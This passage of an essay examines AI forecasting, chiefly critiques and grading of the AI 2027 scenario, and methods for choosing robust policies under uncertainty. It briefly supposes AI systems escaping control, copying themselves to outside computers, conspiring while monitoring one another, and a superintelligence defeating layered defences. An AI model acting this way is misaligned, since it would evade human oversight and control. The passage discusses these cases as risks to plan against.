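The introduction to *AI 2027* calls the story a "best guess" that aims for predictive accuracy, but it also calls that task impossible and the story one of many possible futures. Lifland told AXRP that the team chose what it thought most likely on the main points, such as whether the AI would be misaligned, then filled in details it considered improbable. He recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. He also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, though it kills nearly everyone in the racing ending.

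Choosing the most likely event at every step would not have solved the problem. Lifland imagines a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, it most likely won't, so a story written this way would contain no extraordinary events. But the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%.

The date causes similar confusion. When the story came out, 2027 was the team's most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. If, for example, 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 15%, 2027 is the best single guess but is still probably wrong. The team added a note about this in November 2025.

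### The model behind the date

The story came with a forecast of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a human. titotal (2025), a computational physicist who blogs under that name, examined the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The forecast relies on the "time horizon", a measure that the evaluation group METR developed. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of tasks that take a human expert an hour.

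The forecasters gave about 40% probability to a curve on which the horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, with each later doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for infinitely many doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. One Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than the original. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035.

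titotal accepts that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but finds little evidence for it. METR had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well, and one reached infinity by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months. There were also problems of presentation. The team described fitting a curve to scores on a test of research engineering, but the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates instead. Kokotajlo and Alexander had shared a graph online as if it showed the forecast, but Lifland confirmed that the model had not produced it.

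Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They promised to fix most of the mistakes and paid titotal $500, but still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They called their model the best available and challenged others to do better. Lifland later said the corrections might move their median significantly. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* defends them in part, arguing that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That may be true of the fitted curves, but it doesn't excuse the model for still giving 2026 as the most likely arrival date when the starting horizon is 15 nanoseconds.

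The criticism weakens the predicted date more than the story. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline model mainly explained the team's reasoning and that they had not copied its results into the story. But the plot does depend on speed. The committee faces its choice because AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. Lifland thinks there is roughly a 20% chance that that step would take more than ten years, which would give courts, legislatures and rival companies time to change the outcome.

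### How the predictions have fared

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their scenario with actual events. They graded it again in August. The table gives some of the results.

| In the story | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| AI scores 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| The leading company's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
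| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| Other American companies are 3–9 months behind the leader | They were 0–2 months behind |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | There was no sign of this by August |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | They were about seven months behind |

In February, AI Futures Project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the speed in the scenario. In August, it put the figure at roughly 70–90%. Part of the increase came about because the group had stopped counting some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025.

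Two of the other results matter more to the plot than the speed. A company with a lead of several months could use some of that time for safety work, as OpenBrain does in the better ending, but a company with no lead would find this much harder. On the other hand, China had not begun the all-out national effort that helps make slowing down so difficult in the story. The authors graded their own work, which is a weakness, but they could do so only because their claims were specific enough to be proved wrong.

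Their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the story came out, and he later moved it to about 2030. He then brought forward his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), where Lifland also moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

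Kokotajlo's change came partly from new measurements and partly from a revised judgement. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. At a steady doubling time of four months, that alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, gave similar dates. But the same few people chose the numbers for all three, and AI Futures Project admits they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

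### What readers did with it

Nearly a million people visited the website within a few weeks. Many took the story as a forecast, understandably, given its title and stated goal. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) called it a forecast in the headline but described it in the column as "a detailed fictional scenario".

When AI Futures Project released a new timeline model, some newspapers reported that it had postponed its predicted date for the end of the world. The *Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post the group published in January 2026, says these articles contained substantial errors, including the suggestion that its forecasters had ever been confident about 2027. Journalists also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo,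 although the label beside the graphs named Lifland.

The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland told AXRP that the entries were less exciting than he had hoped. He did think that people who entered AI safety because of the story had a clearer picture of the danger than they might have otherwise.

titotal objects most strongly to people "basing life decisions" on the model, and reports having seen this happen. Nobody seems to have counted such cases, but the worry is reasonable. Suppose a student drops out of university because she expects AGI in 2027. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo himself gave AGI by the end of 2027 only about a 20% chance. Even if he was right, there was an 80% chance that she would need a career in a world without AGI for at least a while longer. A government that funded only projects due to finish by 2027 would be making the same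 mistake.

titotal recommends plans that can survive extreme uncertainty and warns against actions that would be disastrous if the forecast were wrong. This doesn't mean ignoring early dates, since a 20% chance of such a large change would justify a good deal of preparation. Nor does declining to publish a forecast free anyone from having expectations. titotal is confident that AI will not improve itself explosively through software alone, and that belief would affect anyone's plans.

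### Why detail persuades

Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true, but it can make the story seem more likely. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken, had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second answer. That answer is wrong, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

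Experts made a similar mistake. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that America and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that America and the Soviet Union would then suspend relations. Their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, even though this event could happen in fewer ways.

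A reader of *AI 2027* could easily make this mistake, because every event in it has a cause. But the experiment also suggests that scenarios are useful because they can reveal overlooked routes to catastrophe. The first group may not have thought of an invasion of Poland, in which case 0.14% may have been too low. Someone who learns of a new route from a story should raise their estimate of catastrophe in general, but should not give the story a higher probability than the general outcome. Tversky and Kahneman also found a way to reduce the error. In a health survey question about heart attacks and age, 65% of people made the error when asked for percentages, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted each description. A reader of a scenario could similarly estimate how many of 100 possible futures would contain all of its main events.

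Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, describes three "persuasion paradoxes" that make it hard to argue about the danger. One is that the most convincing argument would explain exactly how to cause extinction, which would itself create the risk. Instructions for making an antimatter bomb cheaply would persuade everyone that such bombs are possible, but nobody should publish them. Vagueness is therefore sometimes a virtue, although sceptics reasonably find it frustrating. A scenario can still be detailed without including dangerous instructions. *AI 2027*, for example, describes politicians, spies and company executives in detail without explaining how to make the bioweapon in its story.

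A good enough warning may also prevent what it warns about. If physicists in the early 1940s had proved that a nuclear explosion would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build the bomb. This makes predictions harder to grade, because a scenario that frightened governments into slowing AI down would look like a failed forecast. The AI Futures Project partly avoided the problem in August 2026 by making its forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. That makes them more informative about the technology, but their dates are now probably too early as predictions of what will actually happen.

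Nielsen returns in his later writing to the last paradox, that nobody needs superintelligence to find a route to extinction that people can already describe. Novelists likewise struggle to write characters who are cleverer than they are. A scenario is therefore least reliable once the AI becomes superintelligent, which is usually when the catastrophe happens. Nielsen thinks these obstacles would exist whether or not the danger was real. He concludes that people often fall back on their friends' opinions. He also warns that a story can be compelling without being true, as science fiction about faster-than-light travel shows.

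### Starting from the failure

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, instead supposes that within a decade or so the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have caused it. He expects things to go well, so he is asking which failures are likely if there is one.

He considers several kinds of failure that could overlap. People might misuse AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. AI systems might escape control. A few people might gain power over a democracy, through extreme wealth or by using AI to make its government authoritarian. Authoritarian countries might come to dominate democratic ones. Many smaller problems might also combine into what he calls a "hot mess", which he thinks is the most likely way for things to go badly.

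In his example of a hot mess, people blame AI for lost jobs and turn against it. Construction of data centres slows, and companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. After terrorists use AI in an attack, the American government withdraws new models from the public, so that only the laboratories and the security services can use them. China starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

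One step towards war in this story is a safety measure, restricting access to models. This might stop a terrorist, but it would also concentrate power and increase suspicion between countries. Someone who considered only terrorism might miss these effects, while someone who considered only concentrated power might release a model that helps terrorists. Barak finds that some measures, such as better alignment research and screening orders for synthetic DNA, help against one danger without making another much worse.

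Barak considers *AI 2027* much more realistic than the takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares' book, because it relies less on a sudden leap in ability. But he thinks the *AI 2027* scenario has become less likely. In his experience, models fail by misunderstanding a task or pursuing it too eagerly, rather than by secretly working towards some unrelated goal. If that remains true, developers can use AI systems to monitor one another without much fear that they will conspire. He admits that this might change as models improve.

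His approach has weaknesses too. A "hot mess" can include almost anything, which helps explain why it seems the most likely failure. The outcomes he describes also range from a disaster for one country to human extinction. Because he gives few dates or numbers, nobody will be able to grade his predictions the way Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own.

### The uses that remain

An unlikely scenario can still expose a flaw in a plan. If a company's safety plan depends on a six-month lead over its rivals, a story in which it has only two weeks can reveal the problem, even if the rest of the story is far-fetched. Neither titotal's criticism nor the conjunction fallacy counts against this use, because it doesn't depend on how probable the scenario is.

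Scenarios can also make predictions testable, though mostly for the near future. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than its later ones. Accurate predictions about revenue and coding are evidence about the pace of AI progress, but they reveal little about whether a superintelligence would want to kill anyone.

Using a scenario to persuade is more questionable, because the details that help readers understand a danger can also make them overestimate it. Telling several different stories would help, especially if some ended well. Planning around a single date from a scenario is the hardest use to defend, and the authors' own probabilities count against it. One story can show that a policy would fail in one future, but not whether it would work in others. Planners need a set of futures to test that, and formal scenario planning starts with such a set.

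## Choosing policies that hold up across many futures

Britain's pandemic plans in 2019 were for influenza, and many people believed it was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. Heather Hallett (2024) concluded in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

Officials had grouped infectious diseases under two scenarios: an influenza pandemic that killed 750,000 people (820,000 in the 2019 version), and a new disease of some other kind that killed at most 1,000. They based the second on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, which suggested that only influenza could reach the scale of a pandemic. As a result, nobody gave enough thought to what a large outbreak of anything else would require. Hallett argues that a coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable after SARS and a related disease, MERS. When one came, the government virtually abandoned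 its only pandemic strategy, from 2011.

Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the risk assessments, told the inquiry that her staff didn't have the capacity to work through many pandemic scenarios. A contagious disease other than influenza was a plausible threat, though, even if no government can plan for everything.

Some experts think this diagnosis is too simple. The statistician Thomas House told the Science Media Centre that the claim that Britain had prepared for flu instead of Covid made little sense to him. Another expert pointed out that the 2011 plans were unfit for influenza too, because they never considered holding back a wave of infection until vaccines were ready. Hallett also criticises planners for treating the deaths in their scenario as inevitable. So a second large scenario would have helped most if it had led officials to ask whether they could stop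 a disease from spreading. Relying on one scenario had narrowed their view of both what might happen and what the government could do.

### Starting with the plan instead of the forecast

Robust decision making is a method for finding such gaps before a crisis exposes them. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it for deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the right model or the probabilities of outcomes. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes it as running the usual analysis backwards.

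Analysts usually predict the future and then look for the best policy given that prediction. People who distrust the prediction argue about it instead of the policy, and a policy based on a wrong prediction may fail. Robust decision making starts with a policy, often the one already in place. The people responsible for it agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to run the policy through hundreds or thousands of futures, each with different assumptions, and look for conditions that the failures share. Finally, both groups look for changes that would prevent those failures, compare the benefits and drawbacks, and test the revised policy in the same way.

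RAND tried this with a water agency in Southern California. In 2005, without considering climate change, the agency had adopted a 25-year plan to use 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water. Analysts tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure wherever the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Most of the failures combined at least 10% less rain and snow, less water seeping into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The plan did reasonably well unless all three happened together.

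One remedy the agency could then consider was to keep the plan but compare supply with demand every five years, and take corrective action if the gap passed a set limit. That alone reduced the failures to about 30. The version the agency eventually chose also added some recycling and water storage, and it failed in 25 futures. Other measures would have removed almost all the failures but were harder to carry out. Even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan, since they didn't have to accept a climate forecast to see its advantages.

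The number of failures depends on which futures the analysts included, so 120 failures don't mean that the original plan had a 60% chance of failing. If they had included more dry futures, the number would have been higher. Counting failures helps analysts compare plans and find their weaknesses, but treating every future as equally likely would bring back the kind of forecast the method is meant to avoid.

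A single unnoticed assumption can also decide the result of an ordinary analysis. In 2007, the US Congress debated and then renewed a law under which the government shared the cost of insuring buildings against terrorism. During the debate, two government agencies estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, because they assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied this and 16 other assumptions and found that renewal would save money at almost any other level of compensation.

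### Worst cases and regrets

Once planners know how each policy performs in each future, they need a way to choose between policies. Suppose a government considers three futures: a sudden loss of control over AI, widespread misuse, and a slow erosion of human influence. Policy 1 puts almost all effort into preventing loss of control, policy 2 concentrates on misuse, and policy 3 divides the effort. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

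| Policy | Loss of control | Misuse | Slow erosion | Worst score | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 80 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 65 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 25 |

Maximin is the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst score. Policy 3 wins, because it never scores below 60.

Minimax regret chooses the policy whose greatest regret is smallest. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score any available policy would have had there. If control is lost suddenly, policy 1 scores best with 90, and policy 3 has a regret of 25. Under misuse, policy 2 scores best with 80, and policy 3 has a regret of 20. Under slow erosion, no policy scores higher than policy 3, so its regret is zero. Its greatest regret is therefore 25, compared with 60 for each of the other two policies, so this rule also selects policy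 3.

The two rules can rank policies differently. If we add a policy 4 that scores 61 in every future, maximin ranks it above policy 3, because its worst score is one point higher. Minimax regret still ranks policy 3 higher, because policy 4 falls 29 points short of the best score in the first future. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025), a review of climate economics, says maximin is often too conservative and minimax regret less so.

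Under minimax regret, adding a policy that nobody would adopt can change which policy the rule selects. Suppose someone proposes a policy 5 that scores 100 against misuse and zero in the other two futures. The rule would not select it, but it raises the best score against misuse from 80 to 100. Policy 3's greatest regret rises to 40 and policy 4's to 39, so the rule switches to policy 4. A lobbyist could exploit this by proposing such a policy. Planners should therefore check whether their choice depends on options that nobody would adopt. Neither rule, moreover, accounts for futures that planners have not listed.

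Neither rule uses probabilities, but probabilities can show how much someone would have to believe to reject the result. Return to the original three policies, and let *p* be the probability of a sudden loss of control. If the other two futures are equally likely, the expected scores are

policy 1: 20 + 70p
policy 2: 55 − 25p
policy 3: 60 + 5p.

Policy 1 is the best choice only if *p* is above about 62%. Policy 2 can beat policy 3 only if misuse is more than 60% likely. Someone who gives loss of control a 20% chance and someone who gives it 55% can therefore both support policy 3, as long as neither puts the chance of misuse above 60%. But anyone as pessimistic as MIRI's leaders would presumably choose policy 1, and would be right to do so given those beliefs.

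### A hundred climate models

Real scores can come from the models economists have long built to estimate the costs and benefits of climate policies. These models disagree, so Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) tested policies against many of them at once in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, published in July.

They divided existing models into four parts: population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming. They combined different versions of these parts into 100 models and calculated the best path of emissions cuts under each one. They then tested each of these 100 policies in all 100 models, which gave 10,000 results, and chose the policy whose greatest regret in any model was smallest.

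The robust policy eliminates net carbon dioxide emissions by 2050 and then removes carbon dioxide from the air. About 80% of the candidate policies take longer to reach net zero, and 30% don't reach it until after 2100. The researchers also calculated the best policy for someone who considers all 100 models equally likely, and it reaches net zero nearly thirty years after the robust policy.

This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much causes four times as much regret on average as emitting the same amount too little, and fifteen times as much in the worst case. The largest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Under the robust policy, peak warming averages 2.2°C across the models and never exceeds 2.6°C. Across all 10,000 results, peak warming averages 2.6°C but reaches 5°C.

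Minimax regret depends heavily on extreme cases, so Rennels and colleagues also ranked the policies by average regret. The winner again reached zero in 2050. This is reassuring but slightly puzzling. If regret and welfare are in the same units and every model counts equally, minimising average regret is the same as maximising average welfare, because the best achievable result in each model is fixed. The thirty-year gap therefore seems to come partly from how they measured regret or which policies they compared, and not only from a dislike of regret.

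Still, a robust policy can be strict rather than a mild compromise. The robust climate policy in the study is stricter than most of the candidates, because being too lax could be much worse than being too strict. Whether the same is true of AI depends on how harmful each mistake would be, and nobody has models of AI's effects that are nearly as developed as those for climate.

### Planning without an arrival date

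RAND has since applied some of this thinking to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) reviews forecasts of when AGI will arrive and finds the methods immature. (Language models wrote most of the first draft, under the direction of human researchers.) The report recommends using forecasts to decide which situations to prepare for, instead of building a plan around one date. Military planners already prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

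The report sorts policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some make sense whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring technical experts into government, learning to evaluate AI systems, tracking their abilities and setting up forums where countries can coordinate. Others rely on a guess about timing, so strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if powerful AI will come soon, while waiting to see how it affects jobs makes sense if there will be time to respond.

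Different policies also need different kinds of evidence. An AI system that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what systems can do, even before companies release them. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but better unemployment insurance and retraining schemes take years to build, so governments would have to create them before knowing whether anyone will need them.

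Sarma and colleagues partly accept the common argument that governments should assume AI will arrive early, because being unprepared would do more harm than preparing too soon. Trained staff and good tests would still be useful if AI took until 2050. But taken far enough, the argument would justify almost any precaution. Premature regulation could also protect large companies from smaller competitors, and its harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions it prevented.

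They propose that planners who assume a long wait should revise their plans if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help, or automates more than half of AI research. Elsewhere they warn against letting such signs trigger a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were meant to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy much.

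The two recommendations are compatible if a sign triggers a review and leaves the response open. But a review that commits nobody to anything may achieve as little as the earlier milestones did. The water agency's plan was firmer because it set the size of the gap that would require corrective action. AI is harder to measure than water, but governments could at least decide in advance who must act and by when.

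### Fifteen million combinations

Planners are uncertain about more than timing. Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research organisation, recommends scenario planning as a complement to forecasting. Planners choose several uncertain features of the future, give each a few possible values and combine the values into scenarios. For example, AGI might arrive in five years, in twenty, or not for the foreseeable future, and alignment might be easy, moderately difficult or nearly impossible. That makes nine scenarios, few enough to think through one at a time.

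The number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. Convergence Analysis suggests that people can reason through about four to six features at most. It describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield whose features had 486 possible combinations. Hua and Belfield avoided working through most of these by examining the features separately, but this can hide interactions. For instance, an early arrival of AI could be preferable if alignment is easy and AI would bring large benefits, but someone considering timing alone might conclude that later is always better.

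Kilian and colleagues used 14 features with more than 15 million combinations. They asked experts what they expected, then used a computer to reduce the possibilities to four scenarios that matched clusters of answers. Four scenarios are manageable, but this method relies on expert forecasts, whose unreliability was a reason to try scenario planning. It could also leave out an important future that few experts expect. In robust decision making, analysts instead choose scenarios by looking for the conditions in which a particular plan fails. But this requires a model that can test the plan, and for AI, people usually have to score the plan themselves.

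Convergence Analysis admits that most strategies will probably work in some scenarios and not in others, so planners must still judge which scenarios are more likely. Scenario planning can at least show which forecasts affect the choice of policy. In the three-policy example, if the other futures are equally likely, policy 3 is best whether the chance of loss of control is 10% or 30%, so planners don't need to settle which figure is right.

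### Prevention, response and resilience

Another approach is to look for measures that work against many causes of catastrophe. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting. Response stops it from becoming global. Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone, for example because some people live in remote places or have several years of stored food.

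Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus. Restricting access to dangerous information might have prevented the attack, quick detection and quarantine might contain it, and isolated communities with stored food might survive if both failed. Some of these measures would help against other dangers too. Stored food would be useful after a nuclear war, and the information restrictions could stop attackers planning to use a different weapon.

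As with Cappelen and colleagues' survival stories, the risk of extinction is the product of the layers' chances of failure. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of starting, a 20% chance of becoming global once it starts, and a 5% chance of killing everyone once it is global, the risk is

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Halving any of these numbers halves the total. *Defense in depth*, a short summary of the argument, explains that the value of improving a layer depends on the proportional change in its chance of failure. Cutting the last number from 5% to 2.5% is worth as much as cutting the first from 10% to 5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that it is usually best to invest significantly in all three layers. This makes particular sense if the first improvements to a neglected layer take few resources.

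The layers are less reassuring against a hostile superintelligence, because an AI system that can get past the first layer may be able to get past the others too. If the other layers each have a 90% chance of failing, the risk in the example rises to 8.1%. The paper also deals only with extinction, and a measure such as storing food would not protect anyone from a permanent dictatorship.

According to Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, AI companies' safety policies concentrate on the first layer. Companies test their models for dangerous abilities and promise to withhold a model if its safeguards are inadequate, but they have done much less to plan with governments and other companies for a failure. If a model copied itself to outside computers but seemed unable to improve itself, its developer, cloud companies and government agencies might all need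 to act, and they might not have discussed how beforehand.

Mengesha proposes a public register of plans for such cases. An independent panel would write the scenarios, and each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Officials could then spot gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a data centre. A company might also have to post a bond that it would lose if it failed to act. The register is untested, and companies have reasons to resist it, since they would bear much of the cost of preparation that benefits everyone and would lose the freedom to decide later. Mengesha accepts that prevention still deserves priority for existential risks.

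Narayanan and Kapoor place more weight on resilience in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to transform society over decades, but look for policies that would help even if that forecast is wrong. These include more technical expertise in government, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, research on risks, and help for defenders, such as programmers who use AI to find security flaws. They oppose efforts to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a society that relies on a few companies or systems is vulnerable if one of them fails.

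Several of these proposals overlap with RAND's, although Sarma and colleagues take the possibility of AGI within a few years much more seriously. So people with very different expectations can agree on a fair number of policies. That might be because the policies are robust, or because they require too little of anyone to provoke much opposition.

### Is a broad policy strong enough?

People who expect a superintelligence to take over may find this programme far too weak. Reporting incidents and training officials would do little against a system that could defeat every government. A policy that does fairly well in most futures could still fail in the one where failure means extinction.

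The three-policy example shows when this objection succeeds. Some error in policy 3's scores doesn't matter, because it has the lowest maximum regret unless its score for loss of control falls below 30. But suppose any policy scoring under 70 in that future leads to extinction, and extinction should count as zero. Policies 2 and 3 then have a maximum regret of 90, while policy 1's is still 60. The best choice changes to policy 1 under both minimax regret and maximin. If the other two futures are equally likely, policy 1 also has the highest expected score whenever the probability of loss of control is above about 31%, half the earlier threshold.

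The rules therefore favour broad policies only when partial success has value. Planners can go wrong by giving a policy 65 points for almost preventing extinction. Where partial success is worthless, a government needs at least one measure strong enough to work, perhaps alongside broader ones.

Starting with modest measures and strengthening them later may not solve the problem. The water agency could wait for a growing gap between supply and demand, but a sudden loss of control might give little warning, as Soares expects. Adaptive plans are best suited to futures such as the slow erosion of human influence, if people watch for the right signs and can still act on them.

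### Help in one future, harm in another

Some measures reduce one danger but increase another. Barak's example was restricting access to AI models, which might stop terrorists but would concentrate power. Publishing the models would do the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

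A policy can also be robust to one uncertainty but not to another. Sarma and colleagues want the American government to support domestic AI research continuously, regardless of when AGI is expected to arrive. Research programmes take years to mature, so stopping and starting them whenever forecasts change would be wasteful. But someone who thinks faster AI progress makes catastrophe more likely would object to the policy on any timeline.

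Testing policies against several futures at least reveals such conflicts. It may also suggest a better option, such as giving independent researchers supervised access to a model without publishing it. Sometimes no such option exists. If restricting a model scores 80 against terrorism and 20 against concentrated power, and publishing it scores 20 and 80, each has a greatest regret of 60 and the rule ranks them equally. Someone then has to judge which danger is more likely, or prefer the choice that is easier to reverse. Restriction is easier to reverse, because a government can permit publication later but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

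### Can robustness become an excuse for delay?

Politicians who don't want to act can always ask for more scenarios, and can use disagreement about the future as a reason to commission another study or to adopt only the measures that nobody opposes. Uncertainty can also discourage people who do want to act. Mengesha cites experiments in which people had to pool money to avoid a disaster. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough, even though they understood the stakes and wanted to succeed.

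Analysts can test waiting like any other policy. Rennels and colleagues included slow emissions cuts among their candidate policies, and the slow cuts did badly. For AI, waiting five years to train inspectors would cause little regret if AGI arrived in 2050 but a great deal if it arrived in 2030. Training them now would waste some money if AGI arrived in 2050. Someone who wants to wait should have to show that the loss from acting early could be as large as the loss from waiting.

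Under minimax regret, delaying the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom discussed could easily be the better choice, because a tyranny might make the surveillance permanent. Inspectors, incident reports and emergency plans don't carry that kind of risk, because a government can abolish them if they prove useless.

Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest credible forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend will not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should begin immediately and prioritize what they can finish quickly. A plan that needs ten years should therefore get a low score in any future that allows only three, however well it performs in the others.

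## Planning for futures nobody has thought of

Planners can test a policy only in futures they have thought of. Listing more futures helps, but the list may still omit the one that happens.

Unawareness means not having conceived of a relevant possibility at all, which differs from both ordinary risk and deep uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because he knows every possible result and its probability. A government deciding how fast to cut emissions faces deep uncertainty, because economists disagree about how much warming will slow growth, though they all know what they are disagreeing about. *Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, illustrates unawareness with Iceland's first hydropower plant, which dates from 1904. Importing coal seemed a workable alternative, and the people making the decision had never considered climate change. They chose well, but without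 knowing one of the best reasons for their choice. So the possibilities planners overlook can favour a plan as well as count against it.

### Castle Bravo

In 1954, the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. As Nielsen explains in *Which Future?*, the bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers thought only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. But the lithium-7 turned into tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses readily, which more than doubled the yield. He says the fallout caused many deaths, though the exact number is still disputed, and exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation.

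Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2019), in *Tort Liability and Unawareness*, distinguish failing to think of an action, failing to think of a consequence, and failing to see that one could lead to the other. Castle Bravo was the third kind of failure. The designers knew the bomb contained lithium-7 and knew what a 15-megaton explosion would do, but they didn't see that the first could lead to the second. An ordinary margin of error would not have helped much, since allowing for a yield 25% above their estimate would have meant preparing for 7.5 megatons.

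By contrast, physicists had investigated in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Nielsen is glad that this was the calculation they got right. They could check this danger because someone had thought of it.

He concludes that even outstanding scientists can miss deadly possibilities "latent in nature", and he sees the same pattern in asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He expects superintelligence to uncover such possibilities faster than institutions can respond, so he wants people to develop ideas for new safeguards now, in case a disaster makes governments willing to try them. Castle Bravo supports his claim that experts can overlook something terrible, but one memorable case can't show how often this happens.

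### Adding a fourth future

Overlooking a possible future can overturn the choice of a robust plan. In the earlier example, policy 1 concentrated on loss of control, policy 2 on misuse, and policy 3 divided its effort. Policy 3 was the best choice under minimax regret. Now suppose there is a fourth future that nobody listed, in which the policies score 70, 40 and 0, respectively. Perhaps policy 3 relies on a dozen agencies that share one computer network, and something unforeseen disables the network.

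| Policy | Greatest regret in the three listed futures | Score in the unlisted future | Regret in the unlisted future | Greatest regret in all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| 3 | 25 | 0 | 70 | 70 |

The broad policy falls from first place to last. But if someone then thinks of a fifth future in which policy 3 scores 100 and the others score zero, the greatest regrets become 100, 100 and 70, and policy 3 ranks first again. The ranking could keep changing as the list of futures grows.

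Running more simulations won't help planners prepare for futures nobody has thought of if every simulation varies the same assumptions. A water agency could test its plan against ten thousand combinations of rainfall and cost without considering that a chemical in its pipes might be toxic.

### The argument for suspending judgement

A water agency may be able to tolerate an incomplete list of possible futures. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that an incomplete list is a much worse problem for impartial altruists, who care about everyone their actions affect, however distant in space or time.

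He begins by claiming that nobody has properly conceived of many relevant futures. Some have never occurred to anyone, and people know others only by a vague label, such as "misaligned superintelligence takes over", which covers worlds of very different value. Because an impartial altruist cares about the whole future, the missing details could easily outweigh everything she has considered.

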